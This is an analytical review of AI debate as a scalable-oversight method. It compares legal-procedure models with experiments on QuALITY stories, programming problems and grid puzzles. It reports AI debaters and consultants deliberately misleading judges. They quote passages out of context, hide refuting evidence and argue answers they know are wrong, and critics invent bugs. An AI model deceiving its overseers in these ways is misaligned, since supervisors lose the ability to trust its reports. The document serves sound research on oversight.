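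A judge who follows this rule is right about every faulty car and about 80% of the sound ones, or 90% overall. An investigating judge with a 60% chance of finding the report, the average of the parties' chances, would have to guess in the other 40% of cases and be right 80% of the time overall.

The rule works only if the judge knows which side is better informed. A judge who got this backwards and ruled for the seller whenever nobody produced the report would be right only 70% of the time. If the buyer and the seller each had a 60% chance of having the report, the adversarial judge could infer nothing from silence and would be right 80% of the time, the same as the investigator.

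A party can also show a favourable piece of evidence while hiding a second piece that would reveal the truth. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models this situation. The opponent has no evidence to show but can cross-examine to suggest that the party is hiding something. This exposes some dishonest parties but also makes some honest ones look dishonest. In the paper's main illustration, the two effects cancel out, so for any given evidence the judge makes as many mistakes as without cross-examination. But the party wins less often, so it has less reason to look for evidence and brings less of it to court, which makes verdicts worse.

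Fluet and Lanzi found that a second round of questions, in which the party's own lawyer tries to counter the cross-examination, reduces mistakes when the evidence is held fixed. Questions from the court can have the same effect. But the party still has less reason to look for evidence than it would without cross-examination, so the net effect on mistakes depends on which of these two effects is larger.

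### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

In the car example, the parties' chances of finding the report are fixed. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who would choose to search. In their model, searching takes effort, and the employer can base the searchers' rewards only on the final decision, not on what they found or how hard they tried.

In a hypothetical example, a ministry must decide whether to raise a tariff, lower it or leave it alone. A search for reasons to raise it has a 40% chance of success, as does a separate search for reasons to lower it. If both succeed, the reasons cancel out and the tariff stays the same. Paying a neutral investigator when the tariff stays the same would reward one who hadn't searched at all, so the ministry pays 100 only if the tariff changes. The investigator earns 40 on average from one search. Doing both raises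 that by only 8, to 48, because the tariff changes only if exactly one search succeeds.

Suppose the ministry instead hires two advocates and pays each 100 if the tariff moves the way that advocate wants. If both search, each wins 24% of the time and earns 24 on average. The ministry's expected bill is the same 48. But each advocate will search as long as searching costs less than 24, while the neutral investigator will do the second search only if it costs less than 8. If each search succeeded 60% of the time, a second search would cut the investigator's expected earnings from 60 to 48.

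Debate training also rewards the debaters according to the verdict, so this model is the most relevant of the models for explaining why an opponent might find what a single system would leave out. It doesn't fit debate exactly, because most debate experiments force the judge to choose between two answers, with no equivalent of leaving the tariff alone. The investigator's problem in this example depends on that option.

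Other economists found more even trade-offs. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) found that neither system was always better. Their adversarial court weighs each side's most favourable piece of evidence against the other's, while their inquisitorial court is neutral and averages a sample of the evidence. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains found that adversarial trials achieve a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They also found that the inquisitorial procedure can be better overall, because the parties' wealth limits what they can spend on investigation.

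### What happened in the laboratory

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested the claim that partisan lawyers find more evidence. The researchers gave 104 first-year law students the case of a man who stabbed a friend during a fight and claimed self-defence. The students had five opportunities to buy facts with points, each fact costing more than the last, and then chose which to pass on to the judge. The researchers told half of the students to advance one party's interests and offered them money for a favourable verdict. They told the rest to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also set the share of favourable facts each student found at 25%, 50% or 75%.

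The partisans worked harder than the neutral students only when the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts favoured their side, they bought 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral students. In the other cases, the difference was not statistically significant. Pairs of partisans gave the judge no more distinct facts than neutral pairs did, and all the combinations passed on between 18 and 21.

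Partisanship changed the balance of facts the judge received. Partisan students passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side. When the facts split 25 to 75, two neutral students gave the judge roughly that split, while two partisans gave the judge about 36 to 64, because the one with the weaker case had collected more facts. Lind and colleagues note that this helps if the early facts were unrepresentative, but otherwise makes the better case look weaker than it is. In AI debates with assigned answers, the debater defending the wrong answer will usually have the weaker evidence. If debaters behave like these students, the dispute will look closer to the judge than the evidence justifies.

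Diamond and Zeisel doubted that the result would carry over to practice, because a real lawyer with a weak case might spend the time on other cases. They also thought that the laboratory versions of the two procedures differed more than real courts do. The neutral students were still acting as lawyers preparing a case for someone else, so the experiment doesn't show how well a judge investigates. It also didn't measure whether verdicts were correct.

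Another experiment by the same group, which Diamond and Zeisel describe, did measure verdicts. The researchers first prejudiced half of the decision-makers by reading them similar cases, in most of which the action was unlawful. All the decision-makers then heard 25 facts suggesting that an action was lawful and 25 suggesting that it was not. The prejudice had more effect when one person presented all 50 facts than when two opposed presenters gave 25 each.

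Block, Parker and colleagues (2010), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, measured how often hidden facts came out and how often the decision was right. The inquisitorial procedure did better when the parties' information was private, and the adversarial procedure did better when it was correlated. This may be because an opponent needs some idea of what the other side is hiding to pursue it. When only one party knows a fact, the judge's questions may be the only way to bring it out.

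None of this helps much if the parties can lie freely. In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) ran an experiment with 324 students, using two-choice mathematics problems from a university entrance test. For each problem, two students saw the correct answer and recommended an answer to the others. One adviser earned 50 cents for every student who got it right, and the other earned 50 cents for every student who got it wrong. The others knew this but didn't know which adviser was which.

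Without checks or fines, the competing recommendations tended not to improve students' decisions compared with working alone. They helped when both advisers happened to tell the truth, because students trusted advisers who agreed. Decisions improved much more when the experimenters checked the recommendations and replaced false ones, even if they checked only half the time. Fining advisers for lying also worked, and a $1 fine made them about as truthful as a $15 fine.

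In the most interesting condition for AI debate, the advisers could exchange reasons over three turns. The adviser paid for wrong answers always lied, yet the students did significantly better than those working alone. They could presumably test some of the reasons themselves, which is easier for a short mathematics problem than for a fact about a document they haven't seen. A follow-up, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009), found that competing testimony alone did not bring unsophisticated students up to the level of sophisticated ones. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari also found that adding a second, opposed adviser did not improve decisions when both could misreport at a cost.

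### Which assumptions AI debate meets

In a transcript-only debate, debaters can forge any of the evidence they present. Verifying quotations rules out invented passages, but a debater can still quote a real passage that misleads. The model in *Dueling Experts* suggests that forgery need not keep good evidence from the judge. Each expert presents genuine evidence when it favours his side and fabricates some when it doesn't, so the judge always receives whatever good evidence is available. But the experts also always contradict each other, and the judge sometimes mistakes genuine evidence for fabricated evidence, or the reverse.

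Another problem arises when the debaters reason better than the judge. Fluet and Lanzi assume that everyone understands what a piece of evidence means once it is presented. That assumption fails when a judge has the whole of a long proof but can't follow it. A false step in the proof can then mislead the judge much as a forged document would, even though nothing is hidden.

In theory, a zero-sum reward gives debaters **directly opposed interests**, which consultancy lacks because it has only one adviser. Opposed interests do not guarantee that debaters will reveal facts that help neither answer, and Roger warned that training may not produce debaters who try to beat each other.

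**Equal access to evidence.** AI debate can make access to evidence more equal than courts do, because two copies of one model can read the same text and get the same computing budget. Their information is also highly correlated, which favours the adversarial procedure according to Block and colleagues' result. As Irving conceded, the debaters are not equal if one is stronger or has hidden a flaw. Even equal debaters may not find everything relevant, and two copies of a model are likely to miss the same things.

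**The judge must draw the right inference from silence.** Some protocols settle this by rule. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob accepts Alice's probability unless he stops the debate, so the burden of objecting is his. In ordinary-language debates, the judge has to work out whether a debater ignored a point because it had no answer, ran out of space or never noticed it. This is harder when the debaters have equal access to information, because their silence may not favour either answer, as with a buyer and seller who are equally likely to find the report.

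The first and last assumptions depend heavily on what the judge can see:

| Judge's access | Protection against forged evidence | Help with what nobody mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | None | None |
| Verified quotations | Rules out invented passages | None for unquoted lines |
| Answers to its own questions | None, since a debater can lie again | Can ask about a gap it suspects |
| Source material | Can compare claims with the source | Can read the rest, if able to follow it |
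| Independent source | Can test the claims it asks about | Depends on which questions the rules allow |
| Tools | Can look up facts or run code | Can search for missing evidence |

In Shin's comparison, the judge either listens to the parties or investigates, but an AI judge with tools could do both. In the car case, if the judge hears the better-informed seller and the buyer, and also searches separately with a 60% chance of finding the report, accuracy rises from 90% to 96%. If each party also has a 60% chance of finding it, accuracy rises from 80% to 92%. The judge's search therefore adds twice as much when the parties are equally informed, as copies of one model would be. Both figures assume that the judge's chance of success doesn't depend on whether the parties found the report. A judge that used the same search engine in the same way as the debaters might fail whenever they did, and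 then its search would add nothing.

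## Judges who see only quotations from a hidden text

A judge who can search for the garage's report does better than one who only listens, but in the best-known experiments on AI debate, the judge can't search for anything. The debaters have read a long story, and the judge sees only the passages they quote from it. Software checks this evidence for the judge, but only to confirm that the quotations appear in the story.

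### Four or six pixels

Irving and colleagues ran the earliest version in 2018 with pictures, because the language models of the time could not hold a debate. Two AI players saw an image of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, four or six in total. The judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, picked whichever named digit fitted the revealed pixels better.

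The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels without a debate. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The scoring favored the liar because the researchers ran a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. Before each move, the players tested thousands of continuations on the judge itself, so the results show what very strong players could do against this particular judge.

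Neither player could lie about a pixel, although the liar could choose misleading ones. The liar also had to commit to a digit at the start. Without that rule, the liar won whenever the judge guessed wrong, and the honest player's share of wins with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

Most of the successful lies involved eights and nines. Players could convince the judge particularly easily that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player could have disproved the 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 has a stroke, but wasn't allowed to reveal one. Debaters who can only quote from a story have the same difficulty, since no quotation shows that something is missing.

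The researchers also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could talk freely but reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't reveal it, he concedes that she is right. The judge can therefore learn the colours of many pixels while seeing only one or two. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" in this game, but they played it only informally and reported no figures.

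### What the software confirms

Researchers later replaced the pictures with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. Invented stories suit these experiments because judges can't answer the questions from general knowledge. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges' initial probabilities were within five percentage points of 50/50 in 91% of debates.

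A person who can see the story can check a quotation by hand. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people answered questions about stories with the help of an unreliable chatbot, and the researchers advised them to search the text to check that the chatbot's quotations were real. When the story is hidden, software has to check the quotations. The tool that Khan and colleagues used ignores punctuation and capital letters when matching quotations to the text.

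A match proves only that the quoted words appear in the text in that order. If a story says "Nobody believed that the captain stole the fuel", a debater could quote "the captain stole the fuel" and the tool would verify it. The tool also ignores punctuation, so a debater could presumably turn a question into a statement. An opponent who has read the story can expose either trick by quoting the rest of the passage, but a judge facing a single consultant has no opponent to do this.

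Debaters can mislead a judge without cutting a quoted sentence short. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a story is travelling together. One debater said the family wanted to colonise new planets, and quoted a character's hope that they would soon have a "good-sized community built up". The other said they were travelling to make money, and quoted a grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. Each debater claimed that its answer was "explicitly stated". The judge could be sure that both lines were in the story, but neither states the reason for the trip, so the judge had to rely on the debaters' interpretations.

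Even this limited check makes a large difference. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the debaters' arguments, a model judge made more mistakes because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. Other researchers adapted the idea to real-world claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where debaters link each piece of verified evidence to the address of its source. The researchers remind the debaters that the main objective is winning, "not absolute honesty".

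### With the story open and the clock running

The judges in the first two QuALITY debate experiments could see the whole story but had too little time to read it.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three snippets from the story as evidence. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds per question. Some workers saw only the story, some also saw the snippets, and some saw the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took the worker to its place in the story, so these judges could confirm that a quotation was real and read the lines around it.

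Snippets made workers more accurate, but adding arguments to the snippets did not help further. About half the questions used a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that careful readers had picked as the best decoy. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Workers tended to favour whichever answer had more snippets or a longer argument. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some from the beginning and some after finding them too misleading.

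These arguments included no rebuttals, which might explain why they didn't help. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers added counter-arguments, and 16 judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and snippets, 72.8% when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers paid judges to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments still made no significant difference.

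### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story and removed the time limit. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge's screen listed the quotations in the order they appeared in the story, so the judge could confirm the wording and the sequence of events but relied on the debaters for everything else about the story.

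Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did no better with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human experts did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

Khan and colleagues produced better debates with models a few months later. Their best debaters, versions of GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. In the main test, 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference.

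As the judge, GPT-4-Turbo scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with neither. The 22-point advantage over consultancy probably overstates how much an opponent helps. According to Arnesen and colleagues, this judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, although those consultants argued for the wrong answer on half the questions. Model judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotations, despite instructions not to.

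Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters to win. The debaters were a small open model, Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, and the judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on earlier human verdicts to make it less inclined to agree with whoever was speaking. On 433 questions, the judge was about 4 points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before it had practised against itself, although the researchers never rewarded the debaters for helping the judge find the truth. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words, whereas consultants trained to persuade the same judge quoted less and did not make it more accurate.

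### The passages that nobody quoted

Michael and colleagues read the human debates and consultancies that had ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each. In 52% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues examined 161 wrong verdicts across both protocols and found the same problem in 74% of the consultancies.

A dishonest consultant quotes passages that seem to support the wrong answer and avoids the ones that refute it. The judge may ask whether anything in the story supports a different answer. If the consultant offers nothing, the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding a passage or no such passage exists. The judge in the used-car case could treat silence as an admission because the judge knew that the seller had a report, but here the judge doesn't know what the story contains. Careful questioning sometimes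 worked, but dishonest human consultants still won 40% of the time.

Asking for more quotations isn't enough to solve this. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with debates, where an opponent had chosen some of the text.

An opposing debater helps the judge only by finding the right passage, and in the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the honest debater often missed it. In the debates that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the correct debater had chosen poor quotations 67% of the time, often leaving out a line in the story that clearly settled the question. Michael and colleagues' judges also made mistakes. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, they overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% they stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other.

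Some correct answers were also hard to support with quotations, which contributed to 26% of the debates that judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' analysis. In an example from Parrish and colleagues' second experiment, the question was about an alien ship's main concern, and the wrong answer involved delivering its passengers to bounty hunters. The best reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge with the text can confirm this in seconds by searching for the phrase. A judge who sees only quotations has to believe the debater or infer it from the opponent's failure to quote any line about bounty hunters. The example of the 4 and the 9 involves the same problem, but a simple search would not solve it there.

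### Does debate do more than find the evidence?

Elasky and colleagues observe that debate's advantage on QuALITY shrinks when the judge can see the passage. They take this as a sign that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence and not from better verification. If so, the debaters may mainly be finding evidence for the judge, and a judge who read the passage would do at least as well.

The accuracy of judges with the full text supports the second part of this objection. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% with the story, about 17 points more than when it judged debates. People who read without a time limit score 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues expected a higher figure on their own questions because they kept only those that every such reader had answered correctly. Michael and colleagues' ceiling is also 92.5%, but they estimated it from how often their debaters thought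 the official answer was arguable or wrong.

| Experiment | What the judge saw of the story | Right with debate | Right in the comparison | Right with the full text and no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | All of it, for 90 seconds | 68–72% | 72–74% (snippets, no arguments) | Not measured |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75% (snippets, no arguments) | Not measured |
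| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% (consultancy) | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% (consultancy) | At least 89% (expected) |
| Khan and colleagues, model judge | Verified quotations | 76% | 54% (consultancy) | 92.5% |
| Arnesen and colleagues, all stages of training | Verified quotations | 77% | 68% (consultancy) | Not measured |

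The rows use different questions, debaters and judges, so small differences between their results mean little. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between a model judge that had seen none of the story and one that had read it.

The objection also fits what seems to have helped the judges. Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the debaters could only quote the text. The model judge did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, because the arguments helped the dishonest side more. Of the 16 human judges who replied to a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

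Arnesen and colleagues broke the advantage over consultancy into parts:

- With one consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- When the researchers ran a separate consultancy for each answer and combined the judge's two ratings, accuracy rose to 72%.
- When the judge read both consultants' speeches side by side, it rose to 75%.
- With a debate, it was 77%.

The consultants never saw each other's speeches. That leaves about two of the nine points that the debaters could have gained by answering each other, and part of that may come from how the researchers had trained them. One-round debates, in which nobody could reply, were just as accurate as two-round debates. The judge mostly compared two selections of evidence, and very little of the narrowing that the theory describes seems to have happened.

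Supporters of these experiments can reply that judges won't always be able to read the text. Irving and colleagues had in mind questions about a ten-gigapixel image of the sky or the whole internet, where the debaters would have to pick out the parts worth seeing. Michael and colleagues found that judges who saw 3.5% of a story came within 8.5 points of the estimated ceiling, and they consider this promising for bodies of knowledge too large for a judge to become familiar with.

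Debate saved the judges a modest amount of reading. An average human debate contained about 3,600 characters from the debaters, roughly an eighth of the length of the story. If the text had been a hundred times longer and the debate the same length, the judge would have read the equivalent of about 0.1% of the text. But the debaters would also have had far more text in which to overlook a decisive passage, and none of these experiments tested a text that long. Khan and colleagues call it an open question whether their results would carry over to cases such as a scientific dispute that draws on a large published literature. They add that a strong model may also have learned things that it can't trace to any passage.

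The two experiments by Parrish and colleagues make the reply less convincing. Their judges most closely resemble a supervisor who has the evidence but no time to read it all, and the arguments didn't help them. Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their debates did better. The debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge wanted, the judge could ask questions, and a judge with no access to the story had to pay attention to the debate. Since these conditions all changed at once, the results can't show which one mattered. If it was the lack of access to the story, debate helped because the judge had nothing else to rely on.

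The objection therefore seems largely right about where the gains came from, but it undervalues the opponent. A searcher who wants to win will choose evidence that favours one side, and the consultancies show what happens when nobody searches for the other. The experiments leave open whether a judge needs two debaters to get a balanced selection. A fairer comparison would be with a judge who had no debaters but could search the story for a few minutes. The closest group in these experiments had only the story for 90 seconds and was right between 62% and 70% of the time, but those workers had far less time than the judges who later read whole debates.

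## Judges who can see the material but may not check it

A judge may miss the bug in a fifty-line computer program even when the program contains everything needed to find it. Experiments that show the judge all the material test whether debate can help with this kind of skill gap.

Kenton and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind in 2024. In five of their nine sets of questions, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge could see all the text the debaters saw. They took 128 questions from each set. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and four models served as judge. GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate after a debate than on its own, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers, the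 easier baseline. The researchers suspected that the judges lacked practice, because developers mostly train models to answer questions, not to judge debates.

### A critic that may agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported larger gains from a different protocol. Alice, the proposer, writes a solution. Bob, the critic, reads it, decides whether it is right, and argues for that view, even if he agrees with Alice. Each then gives two speeches, and neither may change sides. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decides whether the solution is right. The protocol is mainly compared with open consultancy, in which Alice defends her solution and there is no Bob.

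The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as right if it passes hidden tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

They scored the judges by macro-F1 because accuracy can flatter a judge who accepts everything. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. One judge accepts all 100. Another accepts 50 of the right ones and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Both give 70 correct verdicts. The F1 score for one kind of verdict is

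2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.82 on "right" and 0 on "wrong", for a macro-F1 of 0.41. The other judge scores 0.77 and 0.57, for a macro-F1 of 0.67.

In each of the five pairings, the debaters were better than the judge at solving the problems. The arrows in the table run from consultancy to debate.

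| Debaters, then judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong solutions accepted, as a share of all solutions | Correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
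| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and they treat that as the safer figure. Debate helped in three pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. The larger Qwen judge accepted about 61% of the wrong programs after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. It rejected correct programs about as often in both cases.

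The Opus judge erred differently, rejecting about a third of the right grids when it saw only the solution. Alice's explanations nearly eliminated those mistakes but also led it to accept many more wrong grids. With Bob present, the judge still recognised the right grids and accepted fewer of the wrong ones.

### What Bob has to know and what the judge has to do

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps when Bob is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats what Bob says as claims to verify rather than testimony to summarise.

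They measured the first condition in macro-F1, but their published error rates allow the same comparison in plain accuracy:

| Judge | Solution alone | After consultancy | Bob's own vote | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 69.7% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.3% | 80.5% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.8% | 83.1% |
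| Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 77.6% |

In the first three rows, Bob was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge working alone. In the gpt-oss pairing, Bob was less accurate than a judge a sixth of its size, so it could offer little help. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than producing them, but debate still failed in two, so this advantage isn't enough for debate to work.

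The researchers also replaced the larger Qwen judge with the same model as the debaters. The judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81, while its score after debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge needed less help.

The second condition is about what the judge does with an objection. If Bob says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through the program on that input, or it can note that Alice denies the bug and side with whichever debater sounds more credible. To measure this, the researchers had a Claude Opus model read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing the code or building a counterexample. When Bob entered the debate, the share of these verdicts in which the gpt-oss judge had checked fell from 82% to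 31%. When the judge saw only Bob's opening and no later speeches, the share was 16%. The programming judges had instructions to trace the code themselves, but the instructions alone were not enough.

Part of that drop may have a simpler cause. In the one gpt-oss debate that the researchers printed in full, Bob's opening was the single word "disagree", which gives a judge nothing to verify. The labels are also uncertain, since no human has checked a sample of them.

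I doubt the second condition explains much of the gain. In the three successful pairings, the judge's accuracy after the debate was within three points of Bob's. A judge who copied Bob's vote would have done about as well, and one who tested his claims carefully should have caught more of his mistakes. The researchers later wrote that the judges were probably mostly rubber-stamping Bob's view, despite their instructions. If so, a developer could use Bob's vote without a judge. The judge would be needed only when Bob has a reason to mislead it, and he had little reason to do so in this experiment.

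### Three debates in full

The researchers printed three complete transcripts. In each, Alice's solution was wrong.

One problem asks for a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or for the answer "No" if no such tree exists. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but Alice's program rejected only totals below *n*. When the judge saw just the program, it traced the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the judge tried three points and a total of 3. The program printed a tree with a total of 5 instead of "No", and the judge rejected the program.

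*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, presents this as a case where the critic pointed out the true minimum and the judge confirmed it. But in the transcript, Bob votes that the program is right. While drafting a speech, he works out the correct minimum and sees that the program would fail, then recalls that he may not change his position and argues that the program is correct. His drafting notes appear in the transcript, and Alice's next speech seems to respond to them, so the judge, which ruled against both debaters, may have found the bug with help from the notes.

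The grid puzzle required extending a small pattern into a larger one. Alice's answer had 165 of 400 cells wrong and contained the original pattern twice. Bob noticed the second copy and wondered whether it was a mistake, but he couldn't say what belonged there instead, so he voted that the grid was right. The judge went back to the five worked examples, found that the original pattern appeared only once in each, and rejected the grid. It had accepted the same answer after a consultancy.

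The third debate, from the gpt-oss pairing, ended in a wrong verdict. The task was to find the fewest points on a square grid that one must block to seal off a disc of a given radius. The sample answers are 4, 8 and 16 for radii of 1, 2 and 3. Alice's program rounds the radius up to a power of two and multiplies by four, which fits all three samples. For a radius of 10 it prints 64, but 56 points are enough.

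Bob correctly voted that the program was wrong, but he gave false reasons. He said it multiplied the radius itself by four and mishandled a radius of zero. The judge looked at the code, saw that it multiplied the rounded number, and ruled for Alice with 99% confidence. The judge also made a table of tests that gave the "expected" answer for a radius of 10 as 64, which could only have come from Alice's formula.

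Elasky and colleagues say that this judge ignored a correct counterexample and invented a special case for zero, but the program they printed contains that special case. The judge compared Bob's main claim with the code and rightly rejected it, though it mistakenly took Alice's word for the formula.

Checking the disputed claim led to the wrong verdict, because Bob disputed the wrong thing. To reach the right verdict, the judge had to work out the answer for a new radius, which neither debater had done. In the other two debates, the judge also had to go beyond Bob's official position. Three selected transcripts can't show how common this is, but the labels on the judges' mistakes suggest a similar pattern. For at least 89% of the wrong grids they accepted, judges had adopted Alice's rule and checked her answer against it. For 35% to 70% of the wrong programs they accepted, they had run through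 only the test cases a debater had supplied.

A judge's own tests can go wrong too. Under the original instructions, the programming judges had to distrust Alice's defence and trace an example independently. Elasky and colleagues found that the larger Qwen judge sometimes responded by reporting bugs that didn't exist. It rejected one correct program, which both debaters had endorsed, because it mistakenly concluded that a line would overwrite the end of a list, which the line just above prevented. Removing the sceptical instructions raised this judge's macro-F1 after consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 and barely changed its score after debate. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because that judge produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read.

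Bob also invented bugs, objecting to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of the programming debates but in less than 2% of the puzzle debates. The researchers say the rates differ because a false account of what a program does can sound plausible to a judge who cannot run the program, whereas several worked examples can expose a false rule for a grid.

### One objection is usually enough

The later rounds made almost no difference here, although the theory of debate relies on successive rounds to narrow a dispute. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only Alice's solution and Bob's opening reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who saw the whole debate. The short version cost about half as much as the full debate for the Opus pairing and about a third as much for the larger Qwen pairing.

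Giving the judge more text from Alice's side did not help the way adding Bob did. When two independent consultants each defended their own solution to the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

This is probably because there was little to narrow down. A critic who has found the input that breaks a short program can name it at once, and two more speeches don't help one who hasn't. There would be more to narrow down in a million-step computation. Elasky and colleagues also note that their debaters weren't trained to debate, and that later rounds might become useful if models were trained to use them.

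### Objections and replies

Five pairings are too few to separate the two conditions, because both held in three pairings and both failed in the other two. The type of task could also have affected the results, since both puzzle pairings succeeded but only one of the three programming pairings did. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge this and call their explanation a hypothesis. They also say that the two failures rule out only gains larger than about three to five points. Replacing the larger Qwen judge gives some separate support for the first condition. Testing the second would require pairing a judge that doesn't check with a critic clearly better than the judge, which none of the five pairings does.

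In June the researchers added mathematics problems. The gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing on programs, scored about six points higher with debate than with consultancy. But the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, so adding Bob merely reversed the drop in score that Alice's speeches had caused.

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 rewards a judge for more balanced verdicts, even random ones. If half the solutions are right, a judge who accepts a random half scores 0.50, while one who accepts a random 90% scores about 0.40, even though both are right half the time. Debate could therefore appear to help just by making judges accept fewer solutions.

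The researchers replied that random judges with the same acceptance rates as the larger Qwen judge would differ by only about one point, compared with the 14 they had measured. They also recalculated the results with a statistic that gives every random judge a score of zero, and the gains remained significant. Plain accuracy also rose by 7 to 11 points in the three successful pairings, so the choice of score exaggerates the gain but doesn't account for all of it.

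*A critic that picks its own side.* The same researcher said that this was really a grader with extra steps, not adversarial debate, and that supervising powerful systems depends on whether the judge can cope with a debater who is trying to win with a false case. The researchers agreed that their protocol was collaborative. They had let Bob choose his side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair, since Alice chooses hers there. They plan to train models in both collaborative and zero-sum versions.

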